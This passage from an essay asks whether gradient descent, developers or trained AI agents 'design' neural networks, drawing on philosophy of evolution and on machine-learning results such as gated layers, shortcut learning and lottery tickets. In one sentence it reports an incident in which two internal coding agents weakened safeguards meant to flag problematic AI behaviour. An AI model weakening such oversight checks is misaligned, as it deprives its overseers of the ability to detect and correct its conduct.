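In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tried several choices of f in gated layers. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a model with ordinary layers averaged 72.8 and one with the original kind of gate averaged 74.0, although the gated model did worse on two of the tests. Shazeer doesn't explain why the gates work, and jokingly attributes their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence", an explanation Paley would have given seriously.

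Gates have since become standard in many large language models. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described why they work as poorly understood. It proposed an explanation based on condition numbers, which measure how much faster training progresses in some directions than in others. If the explanation is right, developers used the design for years before anyone knew why it worked.

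*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes to the Transformer under the same conditions. The models below differ only in the function f and in whether the layer has a gate, and each has 223 million weights.

| Variant | Gated? | Final loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeGLU | Yes | 1.807 | 72.36 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.832 | 70.63 |
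| GLU | Yes | 1.834 | 70.43 |
| GeLU | No | 1.863 | 70.36 |
| Plain Transformer | No | 1.865 | 69.72 |
| Swish | No | 1.865 | 69.60 |
| ELU | No | 1.942 | 64.30 |
| SeLU | No | 1.967 | 64.68 |

The gated variants performed best, which supports Shazeer's finding. But most of the modifications in the study, including many outside this table, did not meaningfully improve performance. One of them was the Evolved Transformer, which a program had found by mutating architectures and keeping the ones that did best at translation. Its final loss was 1.890, slightly worse than the plain version's.

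The variants in a table like this look very much like a population under selection. They meet Lewontin's three conditions at least roughly: the variants differ, the better ones get more use, and later models inherit them because developers copy earlier code. In this comparison, each architecture is a member of the population, and gradient descent corresponds to an organism's growth.

The variation is guided, however. Researchers had used gates since the 1990s, and the 2017 work that introduced the gated linear unit used them to help gradients pass through a network. Shazeer was therefore varying something that had already worked for a known reason, and his variants were more likely to help than random changes to the code. Lewontin's conditions allow this, since they require individuals to differ, whatever the source of the differences. The outer loop of experiments can therefore be a process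 of selection and still depend on reasons. This fits breeding quite well, except that a breeder has to wait for variants to appear and a researcher can make them.

### Graders, data writers and researchers

Trained models now do much of the work in that outer loop. They grade answers as reward models, and write training data when they revise answers to fit a constitution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* broadly divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Models took on the engineering first, and have begun to do the research.

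OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the loop at the company. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the code to try it at scale, catch bugs, and put the successful ideas into the main training run. AI agents helped throughout, but high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what they wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A trained model helped produce these figures by judging whether the agents had succeeded.

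OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives newer numbers. It estimates that in October, without human help, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that these increases don't measure improvement in the agents alone, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

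The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

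OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The figures support that for now, but some of the agents' behaviour fits badly with calling them tools. EconoTimes also describes an incident report from October in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

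### Whether the agents add comprehension

A success rate of 46% measures competence. Whether comprehension comes with it depends on how the agents reach their results.

Some evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found four records from between late 2025 and early 2026 credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent, Locus, combined the steps of a calculation so that the hardware could do them together. An engineer can explain in advance that fewer separate steps mean less time spent moving data. Another agent, Station, raised the minimum learning rate and trained on short passages first, which are the kinds of changes people often find by trial and error. METR judged all four records to be real improvements but none of them deep, and warned that four records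 are weak evidence that agents have fewer deep ideas than people.

The Rundown AI gives another example from Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed a fault in a pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Diagnosing a fault is hard without some model of how the parts are supposed to work together, and testing a repair before using it is part of an engineer's work. If comprehension comes in degrees, as Dennett held, agents that can do this bring some of it into the outer loop.

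But the agents comprehend only code, hardware and experimental results. An agent that proposes a new kind of gate may know no more than Shazeer did about why it works. Once training starts, each weight changes by the same calculation whether a person or a model chose the loss. The agents can bring more comprehension to the choice of what to train, but they add none to the fitting of the weights.

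Judgment about what to try next is harder to assess. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment, and when they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from earlier in 2026, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

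If that advantage disappears, the case for calling people the designers will weaken, but the reasoning behind it will still apply. On this view, people are the designers because they choose the goal, the data and which variants to keep, so a trained model that made those choices would have the same claim to be the designer of the next model.

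## The view that neither process designs anything

Some philosophers and psychologists would object to asking whether gradient descent, the developers or a trained model designed a network. Paley thought that only a mind that understands what it is making can design, and many people still use the word that way. Others think we lose nothing by describing how an eye or a network came about without the word. On either view, Dennett was wrong to say that natural selection designs things, and it would also be wrong to say that gradient descent does.

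### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we reason about causes and effects. From the design stance, we assume the thing is well made for some purpose, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. He held that we need the intentional stance to understand natural selection, although he added that no such agent exists.

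Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that we don't need the intentional stance to explain natural selection. Saying that natural selection "believes" good eyesight helps animals survive would add to an explanation only if that belief could be false, and over many generations a useful trait is very unlikely to lose out by chance. The fact that good eyesight helps is therefore enough to explain the outcome. This argument overstates how reliable selection is in small populations, where slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread. Still, we can attribute those cases to chance without supposing that anything held a false belief.

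Von Bülow rejects the design stance too. An archaeologist who digs up a hammer head can infer the shape of the handle's end from the hole, because the parts of a well-made tool fit together. We can't infer one part of natural selection from another like this, since nothing shaped the process to do its job well. The process is also slow and wasteful. If we said its function is to adapt organisms because that is what it does, then anything that regularly has an effect would have the function of producing it, and "function" would lose its meaning.

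This argument is about the process, and von Bülow agrees that organisms have a sophisticated structure, which he calls "functional complexity" to avoid suggesting an agent. Gradient descent differs from evolution because people designed the training program. Someone who found only the code for the backward pass could infer that the forward pass must store its intermediate results, because the backward pass needs them. Gradient descent therefore passes the hammer test. But passing shows only that gradient descent was designed, not that it designs anything, just as a hammer doesn't design the table it is used to build.

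Von Bülow instead proposes a "selection stance", in which we assume only that a process keeps favouring some quality, so that it tends to increase. The stance applies to genetic algorithms and to animals that learn from rewards. He suggests that it might even apply to the growth of entropy, so we assume very little about a process when we describe it this way.

### Organisms as artifacts

In *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004), Tim Lewens examined the habit of treating organisms as if somebody had made them. He accepted that this "artifact model" helps biologists ask good questions, but warned that it can mislead them about how evolution works. An engineer usually has a problem before looking for a solution, whereas organisms partly create the problems they face. For example, a beaver's dam makes a pond, and selection then favours beavers that do well in ponds.

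People choose a network's loss in advance, so the warning applies mainly to reinforcement learning, where the network's own actions determine which situations it learns from.

The psychologist Edward Wasserman would not apply the word "design" to engineers' work either. In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, Wasserman (2025) argues that people reached many of their inventions by trying things and keeping what had good consequences, as Skinner thought animals do. He is disagreeing with Darwin, who took it for granted that a door hinge has an intelligent maker. One of his examples is a study of 470 violins and their ancestors. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the sound holes changed gradually from circles into the familiar f-shape, which made the instruments more powerful. The researchers thought that accidental copying errors could have supplied the variations.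 Another example is the Post-it note. Spencer Silver made a weak glue by accident, and years later his colleague Art Fry thought of putting it on small pieces of paper.

These histories are good evidence that inventors often don't foresee the final product, but weaker evidence that nobody was designing anything along the way. A violin maker who deliberately lengthened the holes by a millimetre to hear what would happen would have left much the same record as one whose knife slipped. Fry could understand why a weak glue suits a removable note, even if he hadn't been looking for one. Wasserman grants that culture may have turned yesterday's tinkerers into today's engineers, but concludes that selection by consequences "may suffice" to explain what they make.

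He also blames the word "selection". Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, complained to Darwin in 1866 that the name made readers imagine nature choosing. Lewontin, in The New York Review of Books, called "natural selection" the most famous case of a metaphor misleading scientists themselves. The name "gradient descent" suggests only a walk downhill, although "training" and "learning" suggest a teacher and a pupil.

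### Design without intention

Some philosophers use the word "design" without requiring a mind. Philip Kitcher argued in "Function and Design" (1993) that a thing's function is what it is designed to do, and that design can come either from someone's intentions or from natural selection. He pointed out that even in human design, nobody has to intend every part. Suppose you drop a screw into a machine you are building, and it happens to make a connection you didn't know the machine needed. Kitcher thought the screw's function is to make that connection, because it contributes to what you intended the whole machine to do.

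The last-digit pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the screw. Nobody at Anthropic planned it, but it contributes to correct answers, which the company wanted. Its function could therefore come from people's intentions, even if gradient descent designs nothing. One difference is that the screw fell into place by luck, whereas training presumably built the pathway because it lowered the loss.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argue in "Biological Function, Adaptation, and Natural Design" (1995) that a trait is naturally designed for a job only if it has that function and natural selection has modified its structure so that it does the job better than earlier versions did. A function alone isn't enough, just as a stone can hold down papers without anyone having shaped it.

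If gradient descent replaces natural selection in this definition, the rotations in the modular-addition network count as designed, because training gradually improved them. A mechanism that was already in the random starting weights, and that training left unchanged, would not count, however useful it was. This gives "design" a clear meaning, and researchers can test whether a mechanism fits it by following the network through training. Someone who dislikes the word could accept every such result and report it as "training modified this structure, and it now works better".

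### Traits that always occur together

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. In a population where only some animals have hearts, the animals that pump are exactly the ones that thump, so if hearts spread, both traits become more common. Biologists say there was selection *for* pumping but only selection *of* thumping, which came along with it. Anyone who says natural selection designed the heart for pumping needs this distinction.

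Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, denied that Darwin's theory can supply it. They are atheists who accept that species evolved from common ancestors, and their target is natural selection as the explanation. Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then pumping would have spread without thumping if the two traits had come apart.
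2. Such a claim about what would have happened can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits it selects for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the kind of creature and its surroundings.
5. Therefore, there was no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping.

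Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said critics had misread them. They agreed that the heart's pumping helps animals and its thumping doesn't, and that scientists can find this out. But they denied that the theory of natural selection can explain the difference, because selection responds only to how strongly a trait correlates with success, and both traits correlate with it equally. Fodor wrote in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." Animals bred for tameness or better wool have often ended up with floppy ears too, but in that case we can ask the breeders which trait they wanted.

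### Causes and correlations

Sober replies that selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. When two traits always occur together, one may cause this success while the other does not. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves explained that we can find out whether whisky or ice makes a person tipsy by trying each without the other. Biologists can do the same with two linked genes by disabling one at a time. Running the experiment takes a mind, but the difference it reveals was already there.

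A toy provides a non-biological example of how sorting can depend on only one of two traits that always occur together. It contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones, above a series of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, the green balls reach the bottom because they are small, not because they are green. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook wants the fine flour and a prospector wants the large nuggets. Sober agrees that this leaves open whether the toy selects for being small or for being large, but the objection doesn't make colour a cause of the sorting.

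Sober also offers a law of the kind that step 4 rules out. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that if a population has more males than females, there is selection for producing daughters. Every child has one mother and one father, so if 80 males and 20 females have 100 children, the females average five children each and the males 1.25. Parents of daughters therefore tend to have more grandchildren. The model assumes that mating is random and that sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, but where those conditions hold, it predicts what would happen in populations that have never existed.

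In an update for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes success", then selection for a trait can't explain why the trait causes success. That is true, but biologists use the theory to explain why the trait is common now. The fact that pumping helped earlier animals reproduce explains why their descendants have hearts, and this explanation isn't true by definition. Sober's reply therefore seems right about the heart.

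Dennett made a different argument in a letter that Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007) quotes at length. Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin had compared some traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces that form automatically when builders set a dome on arches. Dennett pointed out that there can be no spandrels without arches, so the idea of a by-product presupposes that selection favoured something else. He added that no reasonable biologist thinks animals' finely tuned sense organs are by-products. Fodor replied that a church's architect settles which part is the by-product, and that he was asking what settles it when there is no architect. Dennett doesn't answer that question in the letter, but Sober does by appealing to causes.

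A harder example is Fodor's question of whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Lewens, in an earlier letter to the London Review of Books, suggested dyeing some bears green. If they do just as well, selection probably favoured the warmth of the fur and not its colour. But if they do worse, the test can't separate whiteness from matching, because green bears are neither white nor matched to the snow. Lewens thought this didn't matter, since bears match the snow by being white. In the same issue, Simon Blackburn pointed to hares that change colour with the seasons, which suggests that camouflage is what matters. Fodor answered that hares played no part in the selection of the bears' colour.

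Dennett could allow that there is no further answer to whether natural selection favored bears for being white or for being camouflaged. According to the abstract of Ruth Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, he thinks there is always some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. A designer who wanted white bears would have a different aim from one who wanted camouflaged bears, even if both produced the same animal. Natural selection involves causes that are enough to distinguish a heart's pumping from its thumping, but it has no aims as specific as those of the two designers.

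### Counting cats by their ears

None of these philosophers was writing about neural networks, but we can apply the argument to training. Suppose a simple model has to count the cats in a photograph. It receives two numbers: feature 1 is the number of cats, and feature 2 is the number of cats' ears. In every training photograph, feature 2 is exactly twice feature 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

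output = w1 × cats + w2 × ears

Either feature alone would be enough to give the right answer. The weights can be 1 on cats and 0 on ears, or 0 on cats and 0.5 on ears.

Both weights start at zero, and training uses a photograph of one cat with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is half the squared error, as before, so each weight's gradient is the error multiplied by its feature. The error starts at −1, so the first gradients are −1 for cats and −2 for ears. The first step raises the weights to 0.1 and 0.2, and the output to 0.5. The second raises them to 0.15 and 0.3, and the output to 0.75. The ear weight grows twice as fast as the cat weight, so the weights approach 0.2 for cats and 0.4 for ears. For one cat, the ears then contribute 0.8 of the total and the cat itself 0.2.

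The model therefore gets 80% of its answer from ears, although nothing in the photographs made ears a better guide than cats. The scale of the numbers decided it. If feature 2 is k times feature 1, its share of the output is

k² / (1 + k²)

If we counted pairs of ears instead, k would be 1 and each feature would supply half. If we counted whiskers, with 24 per cat, the whiskers would supply 99.8%.

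Sober's test works on the trained model. The output is 0.6 for a photograph of a cat that has lost an ear and 0.2 if a hat hides both ears, so there is a fact about how much the model relies on each feature. But neither feature affects the output until training gives it a weight, whereas a heart's pumping keeps an animal alive whether or not selection has ever acted on it. The heart's thumping does nothing, but both of the model's features help to lower the loss once they have weights, so both resemble pumping.

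Credit assignment doesn't remove the difficulty, because the gradients contain no information about whether the developers wanted a counter of cats or of ears.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that a breeder's intentions settle which trait selection was for. Here the developers clearly want to count cats, but their wish affects the weights only if they act on it, for example by adding a photograph of a one-eared cat to the training set. The weights must then satisfy both w1 + 2 × w2 = 1 and w1 + w2 = 1. The only solution is w1 = 1 for cats and w2 = 0 for ears, and gradient descent gradually finds it.

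### Shortcut learning

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that went with the right answer in training but doesn't elsewhere. In "AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on irrelevant details, such as markers near the edge of the image, and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

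Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a similar failure on purpose in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer, as the photograph of the one-eared cat did for the counter.

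When features coincide in the training data, chance can also affect which ones a model uses. In a 2020 paper on what they call underspecification, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on blurred or otherwise degraded ones, because the training data had not determined which features they should use.

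In "On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" (2023), Katherine Hermann and colleagues distinguished how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it. Networks with even one hidden layer tended to rely too much on the easier feature when the other predicted better. Linear models showed little of this bias. The cat counter is linear, but its result doesn't contradict this finding, because the features in the cat photographs predicted the answer equally well and scale determined which one the counter relied on.

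These experiments show that the problem is real for training, whatever its merits as an objection to Darwin. They also suggest an ordinary remedy. A mind in charge of the process can help by noticing that two features coincide and collecting examples in which they don't, but not merely by having an intention. Natural selection gets such examples only when variation happens to provide them.

### Facts and the word "design"

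Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, sorts biologists and philosophers by how they treat talk of purposes in nature. Some consider it a mistake. Ernst Mayr, for example, asked why a warbler had left his porch in New Hampshire for the south one August night. On Woodford's reading, his answer mentioned only causes, including the success of earlier warblers that had migrated, and gave the bird no goal. Others consider such talk useful shorthand that isn't strictly true, and Woodford puts Dennett's design stance in this group. A third group thinks natural selection gives organisms real purposes. On a fourth view, which Woodford traces to Aristotle, migration has a purpose because of its place in a warbler's life, whatever the species' history.

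People in all these groups can agree about what warblers do, which genes they carry and how their ancestors fared. In most of the dispute over design, too, the two sides can agree on the facts. Von Bülow and Dennett both think that natural selection has no foresight and that its products are superbly organised, and no experiment on eyes would change either one's mind. They disagree about which description is more useful. A person who reserves "design" for minds can express everything Kitcher says about natural design in other words.

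Some of the disagreements are factual. Historians could find out whether violin makers were experimenting on purpose. Others are about causes, such as whether the heart's pumping or its thumping helped animals to reproduce, and whether a network relies on cats or on ears. What the network was supposed to rely on is a question about the people who trained it.

The word "design" can obscure the difference between these last two questions. "People designed the counter to count cats" is true if it means that they wanted it to count cats, but false if it means that their wish explains why the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. Someone who takes the sentence in the second sense will expect the counter to cope with a cat wearing a hat.

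## Whether a designing process needs a population

Someone who accepts that natural selection designs things could still deny that gradient descent does, because ordinary training has only one network, with no rivals or offspring. Arthur recounts that the biologists Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould raised the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. They argued that the Earth cannot evolve by natural selection because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets.

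### Sorting a group and changing one member

Sober thinks natural selection acts on populations. In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, a textbook chapter, he considers the claim that humans evolved to be xenophobic. Anyone who makes this claim has to suppose that the members of an ancestral population differed in xenophobia, that the more xenophobic members were fitter, and that their children inherited the trait.

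In his 1984 book "The Nature of Selection", Sober imagined a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. A teacher might have taught them all, or the school might admit only children who already read that well. The admission rule would explain why the room is full of readers, but not why any one of them can read. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains why a trait is common, but not why a particular animal has it. Gradient descent on a single network seems more like teaching than selective admission, because it changes the network itself.

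The Price equation, a very general description of evolutionary change, makes the difference exact:

change in average Z = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Z is any measurable trait, and W is an individual's number of descendants divided by the average number. Cov(Z, W), the selection term, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term is the average difference in Z between ancestors and their own descendants, weighted by W. *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that persistence can replace reproduction in the equation, so we can apply the equation to a network in training.

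Let Z be the output of the two-weight network. The first gradient step raised Z from 0.5 to 0.564. With one ancestor and one descendant, the selection term is zero, so the whole rise is in the other term. The result is different for the coin-tossing procedure if we count the old weights and the mutant as a population of two. Their outputs are 0.5 and 0.578, so the average is 0.539. Keeping the mutant and discarding the original raises the average to 0.578, and all of that rise is in the selection term.

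Sorting may not be the only way to create something new. The biologist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve", because something has to produce a variant before selection can act on it. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can nevertheless make new variants more likely to arise. If a half-formed improvement spreads to a million animals, the next useful mutation can occur in any of them. The population preserves earlier gains and gives more chances to add to them. A single network can also preserve its gains, but it doesn't get the extra chances that a population provides.

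### Populations by degree

Godfrey-Smith treats being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, review his book of that name, and he replies to them. He places populations in a space with several dimensions, including these:

- how faithfully offspring resemble their parents
- how much the members vary
- how far one member's reproductive success reduces that of others
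- how smoothly fitness changes as features change
- how far reproductive success depends on a member's own features and not on luck, such as escaping a lightning strike

A typical species of animal scores high on all of these. The cells of a worker ant form a much more marginal population. They vary and reproduce, but they have very little potential to evolve anything new.

A network in training would score high on two of the dimensions, because each step preserves most of what the network has learned and the loss usually changes smoothly with the weights. But there is only one network at any moment, so there are no differences between members of a population and no competition. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the network lies outside the space, or at best on its edge.

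Dennett admired this approach, which he called "Darwinism about Darwinism", but he thought Godfrey-Smith had neglected the gradient between things that reproduce at different rates and things that merely last for different lengths of time. Before anything could copy itself, some chemical cycles and membranes presumably lasted longer or grew faster than others, and new features could have developed in them. Dennett compared them to the student body at Tufts University, which doesn't reproduce but changes as students leave and arrive every year, so that the student body of 2008 kept some characteristics of the 2006 one and lost others.

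Godfrey-Smith had granted that persistence can stand in for reproduction, but said it was less strongly linked to novelty. Dennett objected that Godfrey-Smith gave no grounds for this. In his reply, Godfrey-Smith maintained that things that don't reproduce are not units of selection. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had raised a difficult case with him. Some acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The tree and ants fit together very well, but they don't reproduce as a unit, since a young tree can acquire ants from anywhere.

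Godfrey-Smith accepted that the combination of tree and ants is an adapted unit and explained it by evolution in two populations, one of trees and one of ants. On his view, something can be well adapted without belonging to a population of its own kind, as long as its parts belong to populations. This explanation doesn't cover a network, because its weights have no offspring either.

Dennett is probably right that persistence came before reproduction. But the student body in his example doesn't get better at anything by lasting, so the example doesn't show how persistence alone could produce something like an eye.

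### The combination lock

Arthur offers an account of how it could. He calls the general process cumulative selection and gives three conditions for it, none of which mentions a population or reproduction:

1. The features of a system vary randomly over time (variation).
2. Some states of the system persist longer than others (differential persistence).
3. The persistence of the current state is similar to that of recent states (memory).

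When a change makes the system's state more persistent, the next change takes longer to arrive, so the system spends most of its time in persistent states. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state more persistent. Lewontin's conditions are a special case, in which the system is a whole population and its state is the population's mixture of traits.

The conditions exclude some processes. The toy that sorts coloured balls by size fails the first because shaking it never makes a ball of a new size. Random guessing fails the third because no guess builds on earlier ones.

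Arthur's main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters. The target, which Dawkins took from *Hamlet*, is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. The philosopher Karen Neander used a similar example, a lottery ticket with seven numbers between 1 and 30. Dawkins bred many copies of his phrase, but Arthur uses a single lock. In the simplest version, every wheel that shows a wrong letter spins at each try, and the other wheels stay where they are.

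Let L be the number of wheels, b the number of symbols on each, and p the chance that a wrong wheel comes up right. If each wrong wheel spins with probability μ, then p = μ/b. For Dawkins's phrase, p is 1/26 when μ is 1. The table gives the expected number of tries and how long they take at one try a second.

| Search | Expected tries | Seven numbers | 23 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | b^L | about 700 years | about 10²⁵ years |
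| Keeping matches, in a fixed order | L/p − (L − 1) | about 3½ minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Keeping matches, in any order | about (ln L + 0.577)/p | about 1¼ minutes | about 1½ minutes |

In the fixed-order search, the first letter takes 26 tries on average. Each later letter takes 25, because it already had one chance on the spin that fixed the letter before it. This gives 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 seconds. If the letters can come in any order, a match on any wrong wheel counts. With d letters missing, the next match takes about 26/d tries, so the total is about 26 × (1/23 + 1/22 + … + 1), or 97 seconds. The last letter alone accounts for 26 of them. A lock with no correct letters keeps its score for fewer than two tries on average, whereas a lock with 22 keeps it for 26, so better states persist longer.

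The fixed order represents the constraint that each intermediate stage has to work. We can turn HEAD into TAIL in four changes if nonsense words are allowed. Arthur's route uses only real words and takes five changes, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. Even his worst case, with a single workable path, takes only minutes.

A population helps random guessing very little, because N guessers only divide the expected time by N. In a billion tries, one guesser can expect to find a phrase of about six letters, while a billion guessers with a billion tries each can expect to find one of about twelve. Keeping the letters that match shortens the search far more, and a single guesser can do it.

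Stopping each wheel separately when it is right solves the problem of credit assignment, which natural selection can't do, but the lock also works without this advantage. We can change one randomly chosen wheel at a time and undo the change if the total number of matches falls. The search then uses only a single score for the whole phrase, like the coin-tossing procedure. It takes about 37 minutes on average, which is 23 times as long as when the wheels stop separately but far less than 10²⁵ years.

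Memory, by contrast, is essential. Suppose that at each try every correct wheel has a one in ten chance of spinning again. In the long run each letter is then right only 29% of the time, and the whole phrase appears for about one second in every 100,000 years. Arthur calculates a threshold for these losses in the any-order search:

highest tolerable chance = μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1))

For Dawkins's phrase this rate is 1 in 550. At that rate each letter is right 22/23 of the time, and the whole phrase about a third of the time.

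Arthur answers Sober by pointing out that we can select a dish from one menu or a station on one radio. This defends his use of the word "selection", but Sober's distinction remains, because Arthur's lock, like the taught child, changes and is not sorted from among others. The calculations matter more than the word because they show that accumulation can produce a very improbable result in a single object, so a process doesn't need a population to produce complex organisation.

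### Training as cumulative selection

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets his conditions. The network is the system, and its weights are the features. Random minibatches make the weights vary. The network changes quickly far from the optimum, where gradients are large, and persists near it, where they are small. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last, which provides the memory. He includes the example mainly to stimulate ideas.

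The obvious objection is that the gradient biases the variation. Arthur replies that selective breeding also controls the variation among offspring, yet it still meets Lewontin's conditions. But breeders control which animals mate, not which mutations occur. *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives him better support, since it allows for selection even where new variations tend towards useful traits. Selection still operates in that case, though, because some variants are better than others and the worse ones disappear. The plain update rule takes every step it computes, so the gradient's bias produces all of the change without any selection.

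If Arthur's conditions are what make training productive, removing one of them should stop the network from learning. Using the whole data set at every step removes the first condition, because each update then follows exactly from the previous weights. Nanda and colleagues trained their modular-addition network this way, and it still developed its rotations, with no random variation after the starting weights.

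Persistence is also a poor measure of success. If both weights of the two-weight network start at 0, they stay there forever, with or without minibatches, because the gradient at that point is zero. By Arthur's definition these two zeros are an adaptation, even though the loss is four times its value at the usual starting point.

The same difficulty appears in Arthur's treatment of natural selection. He considers a population of finches in which a fraction p have long beaks, which give them an advantage s:

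rate of change of p = s·p·(1 − p)

With an advantage of 10%, the share of long beaks grows by 2.5 percentage points per generation when it is at 50%. At 99% it grows by only about 0.1 points, so that state is persistent, as Arthur wants. But growth is about as slow at 1%, so a population in which hardly any finches have the useful beak is just as persistent.

Conversely, a good state need not persist. If the same input has targets of 1 and 0, the two-weight network does best at an output of 0.5, but every batch of one example pushes it away from there. A state that fits every example perfectly does persist, because the gradient is then zero on every batch.

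Gradient descent is cumulative because each step starts from what earlier steps achieved, but it fits Arthur's cumulative selection loosely at best. His lock is still good evidence that a designing process needs only one object.

### A population inside the network

Another reply to the objection is that a large network contains a population. Its random starting weights may include many rough circuits, and training then strengthens a few and weakens the rest.

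"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (2019), by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, proposed a well-known version of this idea. They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. Trained alone, this smaller network often did as well as the full one, even with only 10 to 20% of the connections. It did worse when the same connections were given new random weights. Frankle and Carbin concluded that some small networks inside the large one had won a lottery at the start by getting weights that suited training. The large network therefore holds a great many tickets, unlike Neander's lottery, in which someone alters one ticket until it wins.

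Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues went further in "What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" (2020). Inside a large image-recognition network with random weights, they found a smaller network that was as accurate as a trained one, without changing any of its weights. So useful circuits can exist before training. But they used gradients to choose which connections to keep, so they didn't find the circuit by blind sorting. In later work on larger networks, Frankle and colleagues generally had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their original random values, which suggests that training creates some of the winning tickets as well as finding them.

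In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked directly for competition in networks that learn modular addition. Such a network starts with weak traces of rotations at many speeds. During training the rotations compete under limited resources, and only a few survive. Rotations with a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient are more likely to survive. Inspired by the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species, the researchers found that a set of linear differential equations describes the changes well.

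This is evidence of competition, and it helps explain why Nanda and colleagues found only five main speeds out of a possible 56. It is weaker evidence of natural selection. Rotations grow and shrink but have no offspring, and no speed is better than another for the task, because renumbering the 113 numbers can turn any speed into any other. The survivors seem to have succeeded largely because of a lucky start, which would put them low on Godfrey-Smith's scale for how much success depends on a member's own features.

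In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation...*, Erden and Faltings (2025) describe a network's random starting weights as a large pool of variation that gradient descent greatly reduces, amplifying the patterns that lower the error. They stress that this happens only once. The immune system multiplies the cells that recognise an invader and mutates them again, whereas a network cannot regenerate variation on top of what it has learned. They think this is one reason training on a new task tends to destroy an old skill.

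Arthur calls a single round of sorting without new variation a sieve, and he excludes sieves from cumulative selection. The hidden population therefore supplies the sorting missing from Arthur's account of training, but not the repeated variation his account requires. Combining the two replies is not enough to show that training is Darwinian evolution.

Gradient descent does not need a hidden population of circuits either. Training improves the two-weight network even though it has no spare circuits to choose from. Circuits can compete in a large network trained by gradient descent, but that competition is not part of gradient descent itself.

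### Springs that learn

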